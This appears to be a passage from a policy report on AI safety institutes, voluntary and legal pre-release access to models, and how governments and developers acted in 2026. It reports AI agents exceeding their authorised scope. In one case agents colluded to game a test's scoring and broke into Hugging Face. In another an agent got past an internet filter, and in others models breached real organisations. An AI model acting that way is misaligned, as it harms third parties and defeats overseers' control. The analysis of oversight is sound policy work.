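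The suite became outdated faster than its builders could have expected. Going from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to 12 hours takes about five and a half doublings, or roughly 26 months at AISI's February rate, but Mythos Preview arrived just over six months after Sonnet 4.5. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the jump, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest hacking model even when it was new.

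Zero Energy was supposed to solve this problem, but models beat it the first time AISI used it. In the next version, AISI will correct the router and test models starting from both outside and inside the network. It also plans to add active defenders to its ranges, which would make them harder and more realistic. But if a test takes five months to build and the length of task that models can complete doubles in less than five months, testers have to design for models that don't exist yet, and if they make the test too easy, they won't learn how far a model's ability exceeds it.

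### From abilities to effects

The institutes mostly measure what a model can do in a laboratory. These results may reveal little about how the model will affect society, which is the concern of Collingridge's information problem. In 1924, for example, people knew that tetraethyl lead had killed factory workers, but they did not know what leaded petrol would do to the public.

Zero Energy leaves a similar gap. It shows that a model can take over a particular kind of network when nobody is defending it. The number of successful attacks will also depend on how many criminals get hold of such a model, how quickly companies repair their systems, and whether defenders gain more from the same technology. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh says the results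 don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He still thinks the newest models can probably break into some British organisations on their own. This is an expert's judgement rather than a test result, though it is probably sound.

The gap between the ability a test measures and the harm it could lead to is narrowest for deliberate attacks. It is much wider for effects that build up through ordinary use, such as changes in jobs or in how people form political opinions, because testers can't simulate years of use across a society before a release.

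AISI does study some of these effects directly. It has run experiments on political persuasion, a large study of how people use chatbots to look for political information, and a pilot study of how much models raise workers' productivity at common tasks. It has also analysed 177,000 tools that people have built for AI agents, to find out what agents are doing. This last method comes closest to providing the information Collingridge thought people lacked, because it observes a technology in use instead of predicting its uses. It works only after people have started using the agents, but it could still reveal a growing dependence while it can still be changed.

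## Can the institutes get models early without a legal right to them?

The UK institute has tested more than 30 models without a legal right to see any of them before release. But it loses early access whenever a developer, or the developer's own government, decides not to share a model. Complaints began within months of the Bletchley summit. In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* expressed concern about suggestions that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release. The committee asked the next government to name any developers that had refused and to publish their reasons.

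The committee said that a refusal would break the Bletchley agreement, which its chair, Greg Clark, described as an agreement to submit new models to the institute. But the Bletchley statement did not commit any company to handing over a particular model. Leading companies had separately promised "priority access", without fixing dates or saying what would count as a breach. The memorandums that some of them have signed since are similarly weak, because such documents usually express intentions rather than legal duties.

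### What a developer decides

Under voluntary access, the developer decides when testing starts, and therefore how long testers have before the release. It also chooses which version they test. This may be an unfinished model that the company keeps changing, and its safeguards may be on or off. Ideally, testers would get a version without safeguards, to learn what the model can do, and one with the final safeguards, to learn what the public could get it to do.

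Access can also be shallow or deep. With the shallowest access, a tester sends requests and reads the answers, as a customer does. Deeper access might include the model's written reasoning, its training data or its weights. A tester who sees only the answers will find it harder to tell whether a model can't do a task or is deliberately doing badly. In September 2026, almost three years after the UK institute opened, the Commons business committee sent ten questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, including some about the institute's access to models and training data, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026).

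Developers also influence what the public learns and when, since their own safety reports often present the institute's findings first. A company can influence publication without forbidding it by being slower to share its next model.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

In June 2026 the US government temporarily barred foreign users from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In July the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cited these restrictions in *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* as a sign of the risk in relying on allies. Its new chair, Chi Onwurah, said that Britain could lose access to critical technology "at the whim of its partners".

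Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, to approved organisations on 1 September, but not to the UK institute. Drawing on the Financial Times, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. British officials told the newspaper they saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

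Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, discussed the omission in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him as saying that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the US access to the model. He also noted that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to Mint, he wrote that the institute's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps".

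This defence is reasonable for tests of ability. Leading models often have similar skills, as GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview did at hacking, so testing one gives some idea of what the other can do. The defence is much weaker for tests of behaviour. In the exercise where agents acted against real organisations, Mythos 5 took nearly all of the unauthorised actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took very few. Even if some of that gap comes from how often the institute ran each model, testers can't assume that one company's model will stay within limits because another's does.

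On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, adding that "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard.

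The first reason makes sense for a model that can find flaws in software, because defenders need time to repair their systems. But it is a better reason to keep the model from the public than from a friendly government's testers, who could help find those flaws. The UK institute tested GPT-6 Astra early, so the claim about "every new frontier model" can be true only if American agencies had reviewed that model first.

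Waiting for an American review can use up most of the time before a release. Suppose a developer finishes a model three weeks before it goes on sale. If the review takes two weeks, British testers get one week instead of three. If the review takes more than three weeks and the developer doesn't delay the release, the testers first see the model when customers do.

As far as anyone has reported, the White House only made a request, but it had blocked Anthropic's exports three months earlier. Anthropic appears to have complied and said it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to Mythos 5.1. The British government could also make requests, but it had no similar power over an American company.

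On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US had reversed its policy. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced the next day that the institute would be able to test the latest models. The often-quoted 17 days are the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's, which may not be exactly how long the policy lasted. The institute had been without Mythos 5.1 for 40 days by then. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access and that Narayan did not list all the models under test. The one he named was Gemini 4 Argon, made by Google, a company not mentioned in the reported request.

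Britain regained access through diplomacy. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* says Narayan reportedly lobbied for the change, and that he credited a summit with King Charles for helping ministers and technology executives talk. Asked whether the change would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

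### Testing the companies you depend on

The government funds the UK institute, which makes it more independent than the Bureau of Mines was when General Motors paid for its experiments on leaded petrol. But the institute still depends on developers for models. Staff might hesitate to publish an embarrassing result if they fear the developer will share its next model late or not at all.

The institute's publications show little sign of this. It has reported Mythos 5's unauthorised actions and GPT-6 Astra's attacks on software outside its test, both of which were unflattering to the developer. It published its report on Mythos 5 at about the time Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. American policy is enough to explain that decision, since Anthropic kept the model from everyone outside the US, so the timing doesn't show that the company was retaliating. But Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave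 the institute no explanation. A law could at least require companies to state their reasons for refusing access.

Some of the people who shaped British AI policy have also gone to work for developers. ACOBA's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025) responds to former prime minister Rishi Sunak's application to become a paid adviser to Anthropic, less than two years after he set up the institute. In a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah objects to a similar appointment. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Onwurah calls this a "clear conflict of interest" and asks whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage by having the person step aside from certain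 decisions.

Neither man runs the institute, and neither case shows that a company influenced a test. Still, Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to develop a major research programme with ARIA, which would make ARIA's independence matter more to the institute.

The US institute also depends on companies' consent, though it has the advantage of working for the government that controls their exports. Singapore's institute largely avoids this problem by testing models already on the market, but it learns about them later as a result.

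### What the EU can demand

The European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it do so when a developer's documents don't show whether the developer is complying with the Act, or when the Commission needs to investigate "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Commission can demand access through the developer's ordinary interface or by deeper technical means, including the source code. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

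A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Act does not give the Commission a general right to test every model before release. It mainly covers models that developers place on the EU market, and it exempts much of the earlier research and testing. Developers have to notify the Commission when a model reaches the threshold for systemic risk, which may give officials some warning, but developers don't need permission to release it. A British tester with a few days before a launch may therefore learn about a model sooner than a European official who can demand its source code afterwards, though the Commission has much greater power than the tester to get an answer from a company that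 refuses to cooperate.

### Proposals for a British power

British ministers have so far preferred cooperation. In Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), a record of a January debate, a minister credits close collaboration with developers for the institute's tests and calls it "the best way to proceed". When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the government replied that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use (UK Parliament). Narayan repeated this view in April 2026. Regulation at the point of use is sensible for a hospital's diagnostic software, which a health regulator can examine, but it doesn't help anyone who needs to see a general-purpose model before it has users.

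Two parliamentary committees have since called for legislation. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights pointed out in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block any that pose unacceptable risks. It called for a single AI regulator that could enforce the rules.

The business committee questioned the four developers, some of their former employees and government officials on 13 October. Infobae reports that Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, agreed that the whole arrangement was voluntary "for the moment". De Zoete told the MPs that the institute did not certify, approve or reject models.

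The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, praises the institute's work but says that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release". It lists the lack of a legal power to see models as one of ten gaps in Britain's protection. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from the institute. Ministers would decide which risks were acceptable, the institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators "meaningful access", and a significant change to a system would trigger a new assessment.

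| | UK institute now | European Commission | Commons committee's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| When testing can happen | Before release, if the developer agrees | Mainly after release | During development and before deployment |
| What testers can see | Whatever the developer agrees to share | The model and, if necessary, its source code | Enough for "meaningful" independent testing |
| If the developer refuses | Ministers can try to persuade it | The Commission can fine it | The regulator could delay or prohibit deployment |

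The Ada Lovelace Institute has also pressed for firmer commitments. Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary", but Nuala Polo, the institute's UK policy lead, told ITPro in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that his announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Incident reporting was only under consideration. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, relied on persuasion at the start of December. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the UK safety institute's help with independent evaluation.

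In the House of Lords in June, a peer asked for the institute to have the power to delay or prevent dangerous launches. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records the complaint that Anthropic had released Mythos and Fable 5 although the institute had found ways around their safeguards. Parliament could create either this power or a right of access without the other. A right of access would not have helped in this case, because the institute had already tested the models.

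### What would compulsion have changed?

A legal right of access would probably have helped with the refusals that MPs complained about in 2024, at least where developers planned to sell the models in Britain, because Parliament could have made a period of testing a condition of sale. A legal right would also have applied to companies equally. Under the voluntary system, a developer that shares its model spends staff time on the tests and risks bad publicity, while a competitor that refuses avoids both.

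The same law might not have covered Mythos 5.1. Anthropic wasn't offering that model in Britain, so a condition of sale would not have applied. Parliament could have written a broader law, but the business committee notes that most leading developers have their headquarters in the US and China, beyond Britain's legal reach. A company facing both a British duty to share a model and an American order to withhold it would probably obey the American order and delay its British launch.

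Developers could also avoid Britain because complying costs too much for a market of its size. The EU faces less of this risk because it offers more customers. The risk to Britain depends on what the law demands. A few days of testing would cost a large developer little, but an open-ended review could make it worthwhile to launch elsewhere first. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) argues that well-designed regulation can speed up adoption by increasing public trust, which would make the market more attractive, though a badly designed law could have the opposite effect.

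The best argument for keeping access voluntary is that it helps developers trust the testers. Developers who trust them can share an unfinished model, switch off its safeguards and let engineers explain how it works. A law can require a company to hand over a model, but it can't easily make the company's engineers helpful, and they may become more guarded if the tester can also block a profitable release. The committee's plan for a separate regulator would reduce this problem, but developers would still know that the institute's evidence could be used against them.

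Voluntary agreements also provide access sooner, at least at first. The UK institute was testing models within months of opening, long before the EU could enforce its AI law. Ministers could keep the present agreements while Parliament debates a law, and companies might share models more readily if they expected to be forced to otherwise.

Developers disagree about whether rules should be mandatory. At the October hearing, Anthropic's representative said that they should be, and OpenAI's said that some should be, starting with incident reporting. Google DeepMind's representative said the company's priority was standards, and Meta's pointed to the regulators Britain already has. A company can support mandatory rules without agreeing to share every model before release, but its support weakens the claim that any compulsion would destroy goodwill.

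The strongest case is for a narrow right. It could cover the most capable models that a company plans to offer in Britain, and give the institute a fixed number of days with a nearly final version. If the institute missed the deadline, the company could release the model. The institute has limited staff and would have to choose which models to examine, so most releases would face no delay.

For models that developers keep out of Britain, the UK government would still need cooperation from the companies and the US government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would reduce that dependence by giving the institute more work that doesn't require early access. It could help British firms become trusted testers, set requirements for testing AI used in essential services, and study ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. Ministers could also follow the science committee's 2024 suggestion to publicly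 name any developer that refuses access, which wouldn't require a new law.

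## Has early information led governments and developers to act?

Early access to a model does little good unless someone acts on the testers' findings. Developers have fixed many of the flaws that the institutes reported, and in April 2026 British ministers used a test result to warn businesses. But the more expensive decisions of 2026, to stop training a model or keep it off the market, mostly followed accidents or the companies' own tests.

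| Date | Action | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | OpenAI repairs ChatGPT Agent | A finding by the US institute |
| April 2026 | Anthropic keeps Mythos Preview from the general public | Anthropic's own assessment |
| April 2026 | British ministers warn businesses about AI cyberattacks | Anthropic's announcement and a finding by the UK institute |
| August 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic report pausing some training | Their agents had broken into real organisations |
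| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses most work with its most capable models | An agent had evaded controls on internet access |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's own tests |
| November 2026 | Anthropic postpones training its next model | Anthropic's own view of its safeguards |
| November 2026 | Andy Burnham proposes an international agreement | A letter from the UK institute and a cyberattack on a ministry |

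### Repairs and warnings

The institutes have had their clearest effect on small faults. OpenAI says it fixed the two flaws that the US institute found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of the report. Collingridge recommended this kind of quick, easy correction.

No developer is known to have cancelled a release because of an institute's finding. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI knew that the model had attacked software outside the scope of the UK institute's test, and it included the finding in its safety report. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Lords in June that the institute's early access to Mythos and Fable had allowed risks to be identified in advance, but both models were still released. Developers may sometimes have changed their plans after a private warning, but outsiders can't count such cases because neither side has to publish them.

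The UK's response to Anthropic's Mythos Preview is the best example of a government acting on a test. In April Anthropic announced that the model could find flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and gave it only to selected users. These included the UK institute, which could therefore check the claim. On 15 April the technology secretary and the security minister warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that AI models were becoming able to do work that used to require rare expertise. The law firm Wiggin notes that the ministers cited the institute's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. They therefore did not have to rely on Anthropic, which had an interest in making its product sound powerful. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*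 (2026) adds that the evaluation made other governments keen to learn from the institute.

Nobody has to follow a warning, though. Burnham said Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. That doesn't prove the April letter failed, since attackers had better models by then and victims may have become better at recognising AI.

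### The British bill that never came

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie writes that the case for this promise relied heavily on hypothetical abilities in 2024, but that models now have them. He notes that after Mythos, even the Chancellor told banks to prepare for a major security event.

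More than two years after the election, the government had not introduced the bill. When an MP asked in May 2026 for enforceable rules, the minister cited regulation at the point of use and new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, according to Westminster Brief. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September listed no bill on frontier models.

This history weakens Rishi Sunak's argument that governments should understand AI before they regulate it. The UK institute gathered more evidence every year, but this did not bring the promised law closer. Political priorities seem to have mattered more. Just before Andy Burnham became prime minister, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* that Burnham and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reported that by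 September Burnham was acknowledging "risks to national security", after MPs asked him about the model that Anthropic had withheld from the institute.

### The accidents of summer 2026

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents in one of OpenAI's hacking tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

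Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI was running the test but did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

Anthropic then disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that a malicious software package made by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The UK institute's hacking exercise also reached real targets that summer.

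These accidents led to larger changes than any published test result had. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks. Halting the evaluations was prudent, but it meant people learned less about the models in the meantime.

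In another incident on 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Within days, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

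A developer can evidently still stop its own training within days, so the power problem is less severe inside the companies than it was for leaded petrol. But OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves what to pause and when to resume, and by mid-November OpenAI had released the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra.

The accidents also showed a limit of testing before release. In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had called such checks "necessary but insufficient" in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026). ARI cited unauthorised access to Mythos, which showed that a serious incident can happen whether or not a developer has released the model, and wanted companies to report incidents and near misses in either case. The attack on Hugging Face also came from inside a test. Afterwards, in a letter on the UK Parliament website, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons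 science committee, asked ministers whether existing reporting requirements and voluntary commitments were still adequate.

### Voluntary rules in Washington, binding ones in the states

President Trump answered the calls for restraint in September by posting that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He has also argued that strict rules would slow American companies and help China catch up. Yet his administration had restricted exports of two Anthropic models in June. In practice, he objects to rules that would bind his government or American companies in advance, but keeps the option to intervene case by case.

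On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, according to *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, September 2026). Five days later he chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead the new Super Intelligence Force. The accord came days after OpenAI's second pause and about two weeks after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly asked the industry to control its pace. Those two events explain the accord's timing better than any published finding by the US institute.

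Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company breaking a voluntary promise is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He wants Congress to set minimum requirements and let states go further.

Some US states have already acted. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours. Illinois passed a narrower law in 2025 that bans the use of AI to provide therapy.

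The institutes had little influence on these laws. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice, and their advice shaped the later law. Illinois responded to a way people were already using chatbots. But the California and New York laws do address the information problem, because they require companies to report certain incidents even if they would rather keep them private.

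### The letter of 29 November

The UK institute's directors gave their most serious warning in de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The four-page letter is about "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system builds a more capable successor without people, and the successor does the same. The institute published the letter the next day at Burnham's request.

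The directors wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They remained "highly uncertain" but believed that on the current course AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

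They drew on three years of the institute's own research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers. The business news site Inc. Russia (2026) gives these details:

- AI makes a substantial contribution to more than 90% of Anthropic's research work, though the company has not yet seen a fully autonomous process for developing new models.
- An average OpenAI researcher now directs agents doing the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.
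- In September, the agents' work would have cost about twice as much at OpenAI's customer prices as the researchers' pay, not counting shares.

The directors thought automation could noticeably speed up progress in 2027, but they also saw a danger in partial automation. If agents write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to let other AI systems check the work, and errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Based on the OpenAI figure, a researcher who spent a whole eight-hour day checking six days of agents' work would have 80 minutes for each day's work.

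Secrecy makes the problem worse. Companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them, so governments could learn late about the models that matter most. This challenges the institutes' original design, because a model tested just before release may already have helped to build its successor.

The directors acknowledged that they did not know when progress would accelerate or by how much. They said it might be slowed by shortages of computing power and training data, or by AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. They also acknowledged that much of the evidence came from developers' own estimates. A company raising money has reasons to exaggerate how much its agents do, and six days of agents' work may be worth much less than six days of a good researcher's. The case that oversight will become harder is better supported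 than any date for recursive self-improvement, because it requires only that agents' output grows faster than people's capacity to check it.

### Burnham's response

Burnham took the warning to a committee of senior MPs on 30 November and said the world was near a "dangerous tipping point". 10 Downing Street lists four principles that he wants other countries to accept:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
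- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

He also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered other countries the institute's help. He hopes the G20, a group of large economies, will agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at the summit he hosts on 27 and 28 November 2027. The institute is to publish proposed voluntary standards before this year's G20 meeting in Miami. They would cover monitoring advanced models, managing their risks and making automated research more transparent.

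The letter clearly influenced what Burnham said, since he quoted its main conclusion to the MPs. It is less clear that the letter alone explains the timing. A cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline the week before, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools, though investigators had not established who they were. AISI had also raised the subject much earlier, in a May report on whether AI systems would become harder to oversee. That month Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the speed of AI relative to governments "keeps me up at night".

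Before Burnham addressed the subject, heads of state from other countries had called for control of frontier models in a September statement. Brakel (2026), policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, responded to that statement in *We must pressure AI companies*. He wanted immediate limits on recursive self-improvement.

Burnham's firmest commitments were on defence against attacks. His Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. The Budget had already set aside £500 million for work that includes testing frontier AI and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. He announced no law for developers. Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, said in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

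The compact also depends on the United States, whose president rejects international guardrails. Burnham admitted that the world could not wait for the 2027 summit. At the rate the UK institute measured in February, models would be able to complete hacking tasks about six times as long by then.

### What the developers did the same day

Also on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start training its next major model in January instead of November. He said the company wanted stronger safeguards first, and that no safety incident had caused the delay. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were to follow. The pause is only partial, because smaller experiments are continuing, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

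The institute's letter is very unlikely to have caused the decision, which was announced the day the letter was published. But the delay is evidence that a developer can slow down without an accident prompting it, even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

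He also asked Congress for powers that go well beyond the White House accord. Under his proposal, the government could halt a model that had become too powerful to contain easily, and evaluators inside the companies would have the same access as employees. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build later ones, though Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days. Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay supporting limits on how far AI's abilities exceed people's.

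In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, argues that Anthropic hopes to set an example of responsible practice but encourages its rivals to race by racing to build superintelligence itself. He considers even its best practices inadequate. His criticism is a good reason to judge developers by what they do when restraint requires them to give something up. The gap between 14 days and 60 is a modest example.

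### Informed action or a record of lost control?

A hopeful interpretation is that the institutes made informed action possible. Without the UK institute, ministers would have had to rely on Anthropic's account of Mythos, and Burnham would have had no technical staff of his own to tell him that oversight might fail. He came to office with other priorities, but within about four months he had put AI at the top of his G20 agenda.

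The other reading is that the institutes documented a loss of control they could not prevent. The UK institute published repeated warnings while Britain passed no law on frontier models, and developers stopped training only after their agents had attacked real organisations. The November letter fits this reading because it proposed voluntary standards in response to a danger it described as potentially severe.

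Early information has led to repairs and warnings, which are inexpensive. The record so far suggests that it does not lead to decisions that cost developers money or limit their freedom, but that record is short and the most useful evidence is private. The institutes and developers could publish a dated list of serious findings and what each company changed in response, leaving out details that would help attackers. If the list showed that companies had often delayed or redesigned models after a finding and before any accident, the case that early information leads to action would be much stronger.

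A worrying result in a period without an accident would test whether governments act on the information itself, by requiring a developer to change its plans. Comparing models that the institutes tested with models they didn't would help less, because there are few models and developers choose which to share. The proposed standards offer an earlier but weaker test, which is whether companies will let outsiders check the models they use internally, and whether any government will require it if they refuse.
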